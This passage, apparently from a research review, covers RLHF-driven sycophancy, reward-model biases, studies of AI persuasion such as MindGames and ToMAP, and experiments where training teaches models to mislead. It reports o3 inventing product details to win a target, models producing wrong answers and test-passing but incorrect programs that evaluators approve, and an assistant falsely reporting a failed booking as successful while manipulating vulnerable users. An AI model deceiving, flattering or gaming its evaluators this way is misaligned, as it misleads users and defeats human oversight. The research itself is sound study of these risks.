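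Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. In the standard method, developers look for a model that scores highly without moving too far from the one they started with. In the ideal solution, the probability of each answer is proportional to its original probability times e^(βs), where β is the strength of the optimisation. The average of any feature then changes by exactly

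Cov(f, e^(βs)) / E(e^(βs)),

where both the covariance Cov and the average E refer to the original model's answers. For weak optimisation this is approximately β·Cov(f, s). With the score above, Cov(f, s) = Cov(f, v) + b·Var(f). The last term is positive whenever answers differ in the feature, so optimisation raises a worthless feature unless it tends to occur in clearly worse answers.

Suppose a user states something false, and the original model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. The reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction. Agreement then rises to 54% at β = 1 and 76% at β = 2. If the original model had agreed only 1% of the time, agreement would rise to just 7% at β = 2. As Shapira and colleagues point out, a model that is already confident of its answer changes little.

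Strong optimisation can also reverse the effect of weak optimisation, because it favours the few answers with the highest scores. Suppose corrections always score 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and 10% score 5, for an average of 0.5. If the model initially agrees half the time, weak optimisation (β = 0.1) reduces agreement to 49%, but strong optimisation (β = 1) raises it to 85%. Developers who compared only the average scores would expect agreement to fall in both cases.

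In the charity example, suppose a reward model has learned nothing except that long messages persuade 42% of the time and short ones 18%. A system that writes messages to raise this score will pad the short ones:

| Share of messages that are long | Persuasion rate implied by the score | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the writers' habit) | 30% | 30% |
| 75% | 36% | 30% |
| 100% | 42% | 30% |

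The score is accurate on the original messages, and the gap appears only as the system changes them. There would be no gap if the system selected long messages that the charity's writers had already produced, because 80% of those are relevant and they would persuade 42% of the time. The same reward model can therefore be reliable for choosing among existing messages but not for writing new ones.

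### Where reward models and people disagree

To test whether real reward models overvalue such features, researchers have to vary one feature and keep everything else the same. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this with pairs of answers to the same question. For example, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to make it longer, then rewrote the result to make it shorter again. The researchers compared the two rewrites, so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. They tested five features with 100 questions each, and asked three people to judge each pair.

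Four reward models preferred the longer answer 60.1% of the time on average, compared with 33.7% for people. They preferred the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. When one answer was vaguer than the other, they chose the vaguer one about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

Reward models chose lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists about as much. Reward models also chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did. By contrast, general-purpose language models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Developers sometimes use these models' judgements in place of human ratings, so this bias can enter training too.

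Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked at 2,500 examples from the data behind all four reward models. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time, far more often than in the controlled pairs. One explanation is that jargon in ordinary answers tends to come with expertise. When GPT-4o added jargon without expertise, people mostly rejected it, while the reward models still chose it in almost half the pairs. But the study is fairly small, and the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves.

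Newer reward models have different biases. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them recent, on mathematics problems. The oldest preferred long answers. The developers of several newer ones had tried to remove this preference, and those models penalised length so much that they sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. All five models also penalised uncertainty. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

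Fein and colleagues also took questions that each reward model could answer correctly by itself and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then scored the user's wrong answer above the correct one between 24% and 63% of the time. This test compares reward models with the truth, and comparing them with human raters can give a different result. If raters like agreement, a reward model that scores agreement highly accurately captures which answers people prefer, but not which answers would serve them well.

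### Training reward models to ignore proxies

Subtracting points for an unwanted feature can shift optimisation towards another feature that raises the score. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

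Lamparth and colleagues prove that developers can't detect this by testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, even if they know the true value of every answer in the set. Optimisation produces new answers, such as the padded ones in the charity example, and the correction may work differently on those. Developers have to examine what the assistant writes after training and measure several features at once. None of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it.

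Other researchers try to make the reward model itself respond to the causes of quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had an unwanted feature, such as jargon, added the feature to the answer that people had rejected, and trained the reward models on the new pairs. A model can't do well on these pairs by rewarding the feature, because it appears only in the rejected answer. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Almost all of the improvement was in vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose slightly for lists and flattery, which the original reward models had not favoured more than people did.

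*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts from a stricter requirement called *counterfactual invariance*. If T(z) is the answer as it would have been with an irrelevant feature Z, such as length, equal to z, then its score r(T(z)) should be the same for every value of z. Nobody can observe the same answer at every possible length, so the paper enforces a weaker condition. It sorts answers into groups by length and penalises the reward model if the distribution of scores differs across groups. One version applies the penalty separately to the answers people chose and those they rejected, so that a real difference in quality between them can remain.

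To test the method, the researchers made the phrase "Yes, you are right." a proxy for the better answer. It opened the better answer in 80% of training pairs and the worse one in the other 20%. After ordinary training, the assistant used the phrase in all 50 of its sampled answers for 92.67% of test questions. With the separate penalties, that figure fell to 19.78%. The user's suggested answer was correct in these questions, so the test measures whether the assistant had learned to use the phrase out of habit, not whether it would endorse a falsehood.

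Both methods require developers to name the unwanted feature in advance. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) name the good features instead. A language model lists what should matter in an answer, such as accuracy and relevance, then rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of these respects. The researchers also pair existing answers with an unrelated question and train the reward model to score those answers equally. A longer or neater explanation of photosynthesis is no better as a reply to a question about mortgages, so the reward model learns not to give higher scores for length or neatness alone.

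With one base model, this raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, to 87.8%, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for an earlier correction method. The gains were largest on safety and reasoning, while accuracy fell slightly on some conversational questions. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that separating causal from non-causal factors inside the reward model also makes it less sensitive to length and flattery.

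Fein and colleagues instead remove a bias from a reward model after training. For uncertainty, for example, they average the model's internal activity over hedged answers and over direct answers, take the difference between the two averages as the direction for uncertainty, and remove the component of the activity along that direction. The method worked fairly well for length and uncertainty, with little loss of accuracy. It failed for flattery because it also reduced the models' agreement with users who were right.

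All these methods concern what makes an answer good. A reward model that scored accuracy perfectly and ignored length would help an assistant explain the petrol tax correctly to Maria, but it would contain no information about what she would do after reading the explanation.

### Learning causes from text

The strongest reply to the pretraining argument builds on Pearl's point that text also reports interventions. Accounts of clinical trials, failed recipes and repairs often explain what caused the result. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, note that the experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper.

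They also show that a system can learn how to discover causes by watching an expert do it. They trained a network to imitate an expert in small simulated worlds with five variables, A to E. In each world the expert first changed every variable in turn to see what happened, then used the results to make one variable as large as possible. In the training worlds, D never affected E. They then let the network act in new worlds where D was an important cause of E. It ran its own experiments, discovered the new connection and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched rules that relied on correlations.

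Explanations extended what the network could learn. In another task, the rewarded object always had a unique colour, shape and texture, so the rewards alone did not indicate which feature mattered. Networks also trained to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those trained with explanations about texture chose the object with the unique texture. In a similar task in words, a language model trained only to predict text was given four worked examples in which the relevant feature was always one of two. It could then identify the relevant feature when it was the third one, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

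These results refute the claim that passive training can never lead to causal knowledge, but they depend on conditions that are easier to meet with coloured objects than with people. The training data contained the expert's interventions and their results, and the network could run its own experiments before it had to act. The worlds were small and had no feedback loops, and a new one began after every attempt. A chatbot can run an experiment of a sort by asking Maria's brother what bothers him about the tax, but it can't try one argument on him, restore his previous state of mind and try another.

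The explanations also have to be true. In the task with the unique object, all three explanations fitted the rewards equally well, and the networks followed whichever one they were given. If drivers consistently say government waste is why they are opposed, a model may learn that explanation as readily as a true one, because it fits what they write. Psychology experiments are a better source, since researchers assign the conditions and measure the results. These experiments probably account for part of current models' success at forecasting trial results, but they cover only a small share of what people do and mostly record short-term effects.

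### Whether variety makes causes cheaper to learn

A further argument is that with enough varied data, the causal model becomes the simplest way to predict. Suppose a second charity's writers ramble when they have nothing relevant to say, so that 80 of its 100 irrelevant messages are long and 80 of its 100 relevant ones are short. Its long messages persuade 18% of the time and its short ones 42%, the reverse of the first charity. When the two charities' records are pooled, length does not predict persuasion, but relevant messages still persuade 50% of the time and irrelevant ones 10%.

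A language model could still learn a separate rule about length for each charity, since it can usually tell from the wording which one wrote a message. These rules would resemble the collection of fragments that Manheim describes. But a thousand charities would require a thousand rules about length, while one rule about relevance would cover them all. The theorem by Richens and Everitt similarly shows that only a system with a good causal model can perform well across a large enough set of changes.

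Variety in the training text helps only if it breaks the link between the proxy and the cause. Writers at different charities use length differently, but people everywhere may leave out embarrassing motives, and adding more text that leaves them out doesn't fix the problem. For psychology, the argument is most convincing for causes that people regularly describe from several points of view. If one driver blames waste, his sister mentions his fuel bill, and a survey shows that drivers whose cars cost less to run object less, connecting the three can help a model predict the text.

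### Learning causes from interaction

*Reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces its own outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, can avoid the problem of passive data in some tasks. When an assistant writes code and a program runs it, the result is a real effect of the assistant's action. But when the assistant responds to people, the score usually comes from a reward model. The assistant then learns what changes that score, even if no person has read the answer.

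Developers can use real people's reactions instead. Suppose an assistant randomly gives half of the users who ask about the petrol tax one reply and the other half another, and records how many in each group press the thumbs-up button. The difference between the groups is a treatment effect, free of the confusion between length and relevance. In Pearl's notation, the experiment provides evidence about P(thumbs-up|do(reply)), which passively collected ratings could not guarantee, however many there were.

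But it is evidence about what gets a thumbs-up, not about whether Maria understood the tax better, still held her new opinion a month later or regretted acting on the advice. Someone would have to contact her again to measure those outcomes. Ratings arrive within seconds and cost almost nothing, while follow-up takes time and many users won't reply. Shapira and colleagues mention that OpenAI attributed an episode of worse behaviour in its models partly to giving short-term preference signals too much weight. More interaction of this kind would teach an assistant more about what earns immediate approval, but very little about how its replies affect people later.

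## How models persuade people without modelling them

A persuader doesn't always need a theory of mind. A familiar argument or a surprising statistic may work on most people, so winning an ordinary debate is weak evidence that a language model reasons about its listener. Moore and colleagues built a game, MindGames, in which general-purpose arguments nearly always fail, and used it to compare people with OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

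### A game of selective disclosure

In each round, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged each of three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of the three things, and prefers the proposal whose effects have the highest total value to the target.

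The round below is based on one of the paper's examples, but some of the effects are invented. The persuader wants A. The target likes safety, speed and trust, so an increase in any of them counts as +1 and a decrease as −1.

| | Safety | Speed | Trust | Target's total at the start | After two disclosures | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 (unknown to target) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
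| B | 0 | +1 (unknown to target) | +1 (unknown to target) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1 (unknown to target) | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target starts out preferring C. If the persuader discloses that A speeds up development and that C makes models less safe, the target switches to A. Disclosing only one of these facts produces a tie. But if the persuader discloses everything, the target also learns what B offers and chooses B, so the persuader loses.

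The right facts depend on the target's values. If this target disliked fast development, hearing that A speeds it up would push A's total down to −1. The persuader can see what the target knows and values in the *revealed* condition, but has to find out by asking in the *hidden* condition.

The target in the first experiment was a program that Moore and colleagues call the rational bot. It treats every fact it receives as true and always picks the proposal with the highest total, keeping its earlier choice in a tie. It answers truthfully if the persuader asks about its information or preferences, but never volunteers anything. Rhetoric has no effect on it. GPT-4o identifies the facts and questions in each message, and the bot sends a scripted reply.

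Guessing rarely works. Two of the nine facts are necessary, two are harmful and five make no difference. If a persuader discloses n facts at random, possibly repeating some, the chance of success is

(7ⁿ − 2 × 6ⁿ + 5ⁿ) / 9ⁿ.

There are 9ⁿ possible sequences of n disclosures, and 7ⁿ of them avoid both harmful facts. Subtracting 6ⁿ for each necessary fact removes the sequences that lack it, and adding 5ⁿ corrects for the sequences that lack both, which were subtracted twice. The chance that a sequence chosen at random includes both necessary facts and neither harmful one is highest at n = 6, where it is 7.5%.

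When the bot's knowledge and values were revealed, o3 won 65% of about 200 games, and people won 22%. When they were hidden, o3 won only 6%, no better than chance, while people won 29%. Some people never won, and a few won every game. The human games came from an earlier study. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) reported those games and found the same pattern in OpenAI's o1-preview, which won 78% of games when the information was revealed but did not do significantly better than chance when it was hidden.

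In the hidden condition, o3 disclosed 5.3 facts per game and asked 4.7 questions, while people disclosed 2.5 facts and asked 6.1 questions. The content of the questions may matter more than their number. In the 2025 study, people asked about everything the bot knew and valued in about 40% of games, while no language model did so in more than 23%.

In one game that it lost, o3 opened by praising Proposal A for speeding up development and raising public trust, and it repeated this case in its next two messages. It didn't ask whether the bot liked these effects until its fourth message. The bot disliked both, so o3 had already disclosed two facts that counted against its own proposal. o3 then argued that faster progress would shorten "the wild-west phase", and later claimed that A's effect on safety was about three times as large as the others, although effects in the game have no sizes. A human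 player who won began by asking what the bot was choosing and what it liked and disliked.

### Why o3 lost to the bot

Moore and colleagues conclude that people have a causal theory of mind, while o3 has an associative one. On their account, o3 can match facts to preferences already available to it, but it has no causal model of the target with which to work out what else it needs to know.

A persuader could win the example round in the revealed condition with a simple rule of mentioning what the target will like about A and dislike about its current choice, and not mentioning B. This rule uses the target's values but doesn't require predicting how a mind changes, so o3's 65% is compatible with an associative theory of mind. But the same rule would work in the hidden condition if the persuader first asked a couple of good questions. The gap between 65% and 6% therefore mainly shows that o3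 didn't collect the information it needed before arguing.

o3 might have failed to look for the target's values for reasons other than lacking a causal model. Moore and colleagues list several, including trouble planning several steps ahead, trouble keeping track of what it had learned, and a poor fit with a target that offers no help. The poor fit could arise because o3 learned from text written by people, who usually say what is bothering them. o3 may also be able to use a target's values without being inclined to look for them. Similarly, GPT-4.1 needed prompting in the game between an employer and an employee before it used an ability it already had.

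GPT-4o's errors in reading the messages probably made both sides lose some games. A human rater checked 74 messages and found that it had missed 8 of the 34 that disclosed a fact and 3 of the 17 that asked a question. But o3 won most of its games against the same bot and message reader when it could see the bot's values, so these errors can't explain why it did so much worse when those values were hidden.

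Moore and colleagues tested nothing newer than o3, so their study doesn't show whether current models would still fail. In the hidden condition, o3 did no better than o1-preview. GPT-5 did well at rock-paper-scissors, but that game doesn't require a player to find out what the opponent wants, which is the hard part of MindGames.

### Persuading people instead of the bot

Moore and colleagues then replaced the bot with human targets. In the second experiment, they told each target what to like and dislike, and paid a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. In the third, the targets used their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table gives the share of games in which the target chose the persuader's proposal.

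| Target | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, revealed | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People playing assigned roles | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

People no longer had an advantage over o3 when the target's mind was hidden. o3 won somewhat more often, although neither difference was statistically significant. In the revealed condition, o3 did significantly better than people in both experiments.

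o3 achieved this while asking very few questions. When values were hidden, it asked role-players 0.4 questions per game and disclosed 4.4 facts, and it asked people with their own values 0.6 questions and disclosed 5.1 facts. The human persuaders asked role-players 1.6 questions and disclosed 1.9 facts, and they asked people with their own values 1.3 questions and disclosed 2.6 facts.

Human targets made this easier by volunteering what they cared about. In a game about ocean energy, one told o3 that ocean health mattered most. But their openness can't be the whole explanation. Moore and colleagues worked out what the rational bot would have chosen given the same facts as each human target. In the hidden games with role-players, the bot would have sided with o3 only 2% of the time, compared with 51% for the human targets. So o3 mostly hadn't disclosed the two facts that would have changed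 the bot's choice, and people often agreed with it anyway.

Some of the role-players may have been accommodating. When two proposals were equally good, the bot kept its first choice, while a person could give way without being worse off. Across the games with role-players, the human target and the bot made different but equally good choices 20% of the time. In another 19%, the person's choice was better by the assigned values once all the facts were counted. The bot's choice was almost never better. So o3 didn't win by talking role-players into choices that were worse for them than the bot's.

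People also accepted information that wasn't part of the game. Another target in the ocean energy scenario asked how Proposal B would help marine life. o3 replied that the devices would float on light moorings, that slow turbines would prevent fish strikes, and that 2% of revenue would go to restoring kelp and coral. The game specifies only whether each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect marine health. o3 had made up all these details, and the target chose B.

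The human persuaders didn't rely on detailed models of their targets either. Their disclosures would have persuaded the bot in only 2% of hidden games with role-players, and they asked far fewer questions than people had asked the bot. Moore and colleagues suggest that people make the effort to use planning theory of mind only when nothing else works.

The results with human targets are much less secure than those with the bot. Moore and colleagues excluded every game in which the target's first choice didn't fit the assigned or estimated values. This removed 182 of the 413 games with role-players and 224 of the 422 with people's own values. They also left out about 50 unfinished games in each experiment. The 94% figure comes from 17 wins in 18 games, out of the 83 that o3 completed in that condition. Even if the 18 games were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about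 73% to almost 100%.

When the researchers kept the excluded games, o3's lead over human persuaders in the hidden-values condition became significant in the third experiment. The difference between o3's results with hidden and revealed values, which had looked large, was no longer significant. This analysis has a weakness too, because some of the extra targets may have favoured the persuader's proposal from the start. So there is fairly good evidence that o3 was at least as persuasive as ordinary people, but only weak evidence that seeing someone's real values helps it much.

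Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 succeeded in the third experiment by disclosing a large number of facts, perhaps because training had rewarded length, but their statistics give this little support. Once they controlled for persuader and condition, the number of facts disclosed didn't predict success in either experiment with human targets. Longer messages were associated with less success among role-players, although persuaders may have written more because a target was resisting.

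### Training a model to track its opponent

If o3 persuades without much of a model of its listener, a system with such a model might do better. *ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2026) tested this by giving small language models explicit information about what their opponent thinks. The opponents were also language models, and each side spoke three times.

Before each turn, the persuader receives three likely objections to its claim that it has generated itself. A separate program reads the conversation and estimates how strongly the opponent agrees with each one. If the persuader is arguing for the petrol tax, the objections might be that the tax hurts poor families, that drivers have no alternative and that the government will waste the money. If the program estimates that the opponent strongly agrees only with the second, the persuader can focus on alternatives such as buses.

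Reinforcement learning then teaches the persuader to use these estimates by rewarding replies that change the opponent's opinion. Han and colleagues ask the opponent to rate both the claim and its opposite from 0 to 4, because language models sometimes agree with both. If the two ratings are a and b, the agreement score is

S = 0.5 + (a − b) / 8.

An opponent that starts with ratings of 1 and 3 has a score of 0.25. If it ends with 3 and 1, its score is 0.75, a shift of 50 points.

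The table gives the average shift across three sets of topics and three opponents.

| Persuader | Starting model | Reinforcement learning only | With the opponent's estimated views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 11.8 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 12.4 | 21.8 | 24.4 |

GPT-4o, a far larger model without this training, averaged 12.5. The advantage grew in longer conversations. After ten turns, Qwen with the estimates was about 11 points ahead of Qwen with reinforcement learning alone, which had stopped improving.

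The improvement came mostly from the estimates of the opponent's attitudes. Against the opponent used in training, the Qwen persuader averaged 19.2 points with both the objections and the estimates, 11.9 with the objections alone, and 14.7 with neither. Replacing the estimates with the opponent's actual answers raised the average only to 19.4. Without training, information about the opponent helped little. It raised GPT-4o's shift from 10.2 to 11.7 and made no real difference to DeepSeek-R1's.

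These results show that modelling an opponent can help a persuader, but the model here is narrow. The program that estimates attitudes learned from one opponent's answers. Against a different opponent, Llama 3.1, the Qwen persuader did slightly worse with the estimates than without them on all three sets of topics. The program also learned which attitudes go with which conversations, not how an argument changes them. This is closer to what Moore and colleagues call an associative theory of mind, with a planner trained to exploit it.

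No one in the study tried to persuade a person. Human experts read 100 of the conversations and judged the opponent's final opinion. Their judgments matched the opponent's own rating 78% of the time. This shows that the opponent's ratings usually fit what it wrote, but a person reading the same arguments might not have changed their opinion at all.

### What changes people's minds

Large experiments can compare the possible sources of a chatbot's persuasiveness more directly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had almost 77,000 people each discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers varied the models' post-training, their prompts and the information they had about each person, then measured how much people's opinions changed.

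Post-training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting made them up to 27% more persuasive. A 51% increase would raise an average change of 8 points to about 12. In one kind of post-training, a reward model scored several possible replies for persuasiveness, and the chatbot sent the highest-scoring one. Personalisation, which gave the model information about the individual, added much less.

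The persuasive versions all had a high density of factual claims. The most effective of eight prompts told the model to persuade with information. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that this prompt beat a plain instruction to persuade by 2.26 percentage points. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A model pushed to produce more facts may run out of true ones that support its case, as o3 did when it described turbines that didn't exist.

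The small gain from personalisation is only limited evidence that persuasion doesn't depend on a detailed model of the listener. The chatbots could already adapt to what people wrote during the conversation, so the experiment measured only the benefit of extra information. The models may also have used that information poorly, as the digital twins and the untrained persuaders did, and a persuader that used it well might benefit much more.

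Dense information doesn't always help either. Chen and colleagues tested the same information prompt in an experiment with 12,988 Americans in August 2025. Overall, it was no more persuasive than a plain prompt. It seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 slightly, but it reduced GPT-4.1's average effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. The experiment covered only two issues, far fewer than Hackenburg and colleagues did, but it shows that a prompt that works for one model may not work for another.

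The researchers mainly wanted to compare chatbots with campaign advertisements. Some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video in which a person argued for giving illegal immigrants cheaper tuition at state colleges, and others discussed the issue with a chatbot. The video increased the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots increased it by an average of 20.3. For opposition to a higher minimum wage, the increases were 5.9 points for a video and 13.6 for the chatbots. The minimum wage video failed to play, so its figure is an adjusted estimate from an earlier study.

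All four chatbots were more persuasive than the advertisement on both issues. In an earlier comparison by the same researchers, Claude 3.5 had not differed significantly from human campaign material. But the chatbots also had more time to argue. The median conversation contained 614 words from the chatbot, several times as many as a speaker can say in a minute, and people could ask about whatever bothered them. The comparison can help a campaign decide how to spend its money, but it doesn't separate the quality of the arguments from the advantages of a longer, two-way conversation. Chen and colleagues also measured opinions only immediately afterwards.

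Comparing AI systems with people who can also respond avoids part of this problem. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations matter because they are behaviour and not just stated opinion, and simulated audiences have been particularly poor at predicting whether people act on their opinions.

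These professionals presumably know a lot about reading an audience. If a system can outperform them, either it reads people even better or reading people matters less than other advantages, such as having thousands of facts to hand and never getting tired or flustered. The size of the effect doesn't show which, so an experiment would have to remove one advantage at a time, for example by limiting both sides to the same short list of facts, so that the persuader could gain only by choosing well among them. MindGames does this with the bot, and o3 did worse than ordinary people there.

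Larger models seem to write more persuasive short texts mostly because they are better at basics such as staying on topic. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that the larger models' advantage mostly disappeared after accounting for this basic competence.

### Measuring persuasion without people

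Experiments of this size are expensive, so developers often use automated tests, in which a program or another language model plays the listener or judges the result. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine such tests on the same 15 models. In one, the model tries to talk a simulated person into eating less meat. In another, it plays a con artist asking for money. In a third, it has to get another model to say a secret word without noticing.

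The tests ranked the models very differently. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Among the eight tests that gave stable results, the average correlation between two rankings was 0.25. The individual tests were consistent enough that random error is unlikely to explain the low correlation. Among the five most capable models, which regulators worry about most, the average correlation was zero.

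Some of the disagreement comes from models refusing to take part. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game with the secret word, and the researchers scored each refusal as a failure to persuade. Leaving refusals out raised the average correlation to 0.34. Other models declined less openly. In a test where models are asked to write a paragraph supporting a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim 64% of the time. When it argued for the false claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for a typical model. A very persuasive model can therefore score low on this test because it is unwilling to mislead.

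General ability is another part of the explanation. A test on social and political opinions ranked models in an order that correlated at 0.90 with their scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and instruction following, so the ranking may add little information about persuasion in particular.

Dementaviciute and colleagues didn't compare the rankings with effects on people, but their results limit how well the tests can predict such effects. If k rankings have an average correlation of ρ with each other, their average correlation with any other ranking can be at most

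√((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k).

The eight tests' rankings of the 15 models have an average correlation of ρ = 0.25 with each other. Their average correlation with a ranking of the models by how much they change people's minds therefore could not exceed about 0.59. One or two of the tests might still match that ranking closely, but nobody could tell which without an experiment on people.

There may also be no single ranking of models by persuasiveness for the tests to match. A model that is good at explaining a policy could be bad at extracting money, so each test might accurately measure a different kind of influence. The five tests of open argument agreed with each other fairly well (0.56), but the three involving manipulation did not agree with each other or with the other five. With so few tests, this split could be due to chance.

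Seven of the nine tests also use GPT-4.1-mini as the listener, so a model might score well by finding arguments that work on GPT-4.1-mini, even if they don't persuade people. Pretesting messages on simulated audiences has the same problem. The researchers could check one test against human judgements. Their automated judge agreed with people 77% of the time about which of two written arguments was more persuasive, though choosing the more persuasive text is different from being persuaded by it.

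### Persuasion that leaves the work to the listener

Persuasion can be honest even without a model of the listener. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, distinguish *rational persuasion*, which appeals openly to reasons and evidence, from *manipulation*, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Someone who persuades rationally can mostly rely on listeners to work out how the reasons apply to them. A chatbot that tells Maria's brother about the rebate for drivers doesn't need to know that he drives, because he can see for himself what it means for his fuel bill.

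A persuader can make up for not knowing the listener by supplying many facts. Suppose ten facts bear on the petrol tax, and two of them would each be enough to change a given person's mind. Which two varies from person to person. Offering one fact at random would persuade 20% of people, offering five would persuade 78%, and offering all ten would persuade everyone. A persuader who first finds out what each person cares about could also persuade everyone, using only one fact per person.

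This strategy works as long as the extra facts do no harm. In MindGames, some of them make a rival proposal more attractive, and a persuader who doesn't know the target can't tell which to leave out. Extra facts do less harm in most political conversations, because there are only two sides and listeners can ignore what doesn't interest them. On this view, the same strategy explains why o3 failed against the bot and succeeded with people.

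The charitable reading depends on the facts being true, and o3's inventions and the results of Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that they often aren't. A target who chooses a proposal because of its imaginary coral fund responds sensibly to the evidence but ends up with a false belief. Jones and Bergen count this as deception, even if the system didn't intend to mislead. They also point out that a persuader can select true facts so one-sidedly that rational persuasion can't be distinguished from manipulation. In the games with the bot, the persuader could win only by withholding facts that would have led the target to a better choice.

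It is also unclear how the facts persuade people. Moore and colleagues discuss an influential theory by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo that describes two routes to persuasion. On the *central route*, people think carefully about a message's content, so a reader might change her mind because one fact out of twenty matters to her. On the *peripheral route*, which takes less effort, people respond to surface cues, so twenty facts might persuade her because she assumes that someone who knows so much is probably right. Only the central route fits the charitable reading. Moore and colleagues expect that people would persuade careful listeners better than o3 does, because people can tailor their arguments, but they haven't tested this.

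Researchers could test whether people respond to the number of facts or to their relevance by varying the two independently. One group would receive two facts that bear on their concerns, a second would receive the same two mixed with eighteen irrelevant ones, and a third would receive only the eighteen. If the second group were persuaded more than the first, the extra facts would be working as a cue. If those two groups were persuaded equally and the third not at all, people would be picking out the facts that matter to them.

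## What follows when human approval is the target

Training a model only to win approval can also make it more persuasive. Several experiments have tested what this training does when people approve of answers for reasons unrelated to quality.

### Wrong answers that evaluators believe

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's preferences, using two tasks with known right answers. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program. People judged work the models produced before and after this training. They had three minutes for each answer or ten for each program, and earned more for judging correctly.

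| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it made their wrong answers much more convincing. Approval is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct. For example, if half of all answers are correct and people approve 80% of the correct ones and 41% of the wrong ones, an approved answer has a 66% chance of being correct. That chance falls to 55% if people approve 65% of the wrong ones.

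The trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and made up more believable evidence. Evaluators spent slightly longer on its programs than on the earlier model's, so carelessness doesn't explain why they believed it.

The programming result is especially useful because the reward contained so little information about people. Wen and colleagues had noticed that evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. After training, some of its incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote themselves. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while before training, the model's program for the same problem had passed 58.3%. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on the tests it had learned to pass.

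When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and are now old. The experiment shows that ordinary training can have this effect, but not how often it does in current assistants.

### Learning which users to mislead

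Developers can also train models on users' reactions. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated this with a small Llama model and users played by other language models. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error, so the assistant learned to say the booking had succeeded.

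In other settings, some simulated users rewarded the assistant for encouraging harmful choices. The assistant learned to do this within a few rounds of training, although it started from a version trained to be safe and found new behaviour only through random variation in its replies. When just 2% of users gave this kind of feedback, it learned to recognise them from their background and behaved well with almost everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change.

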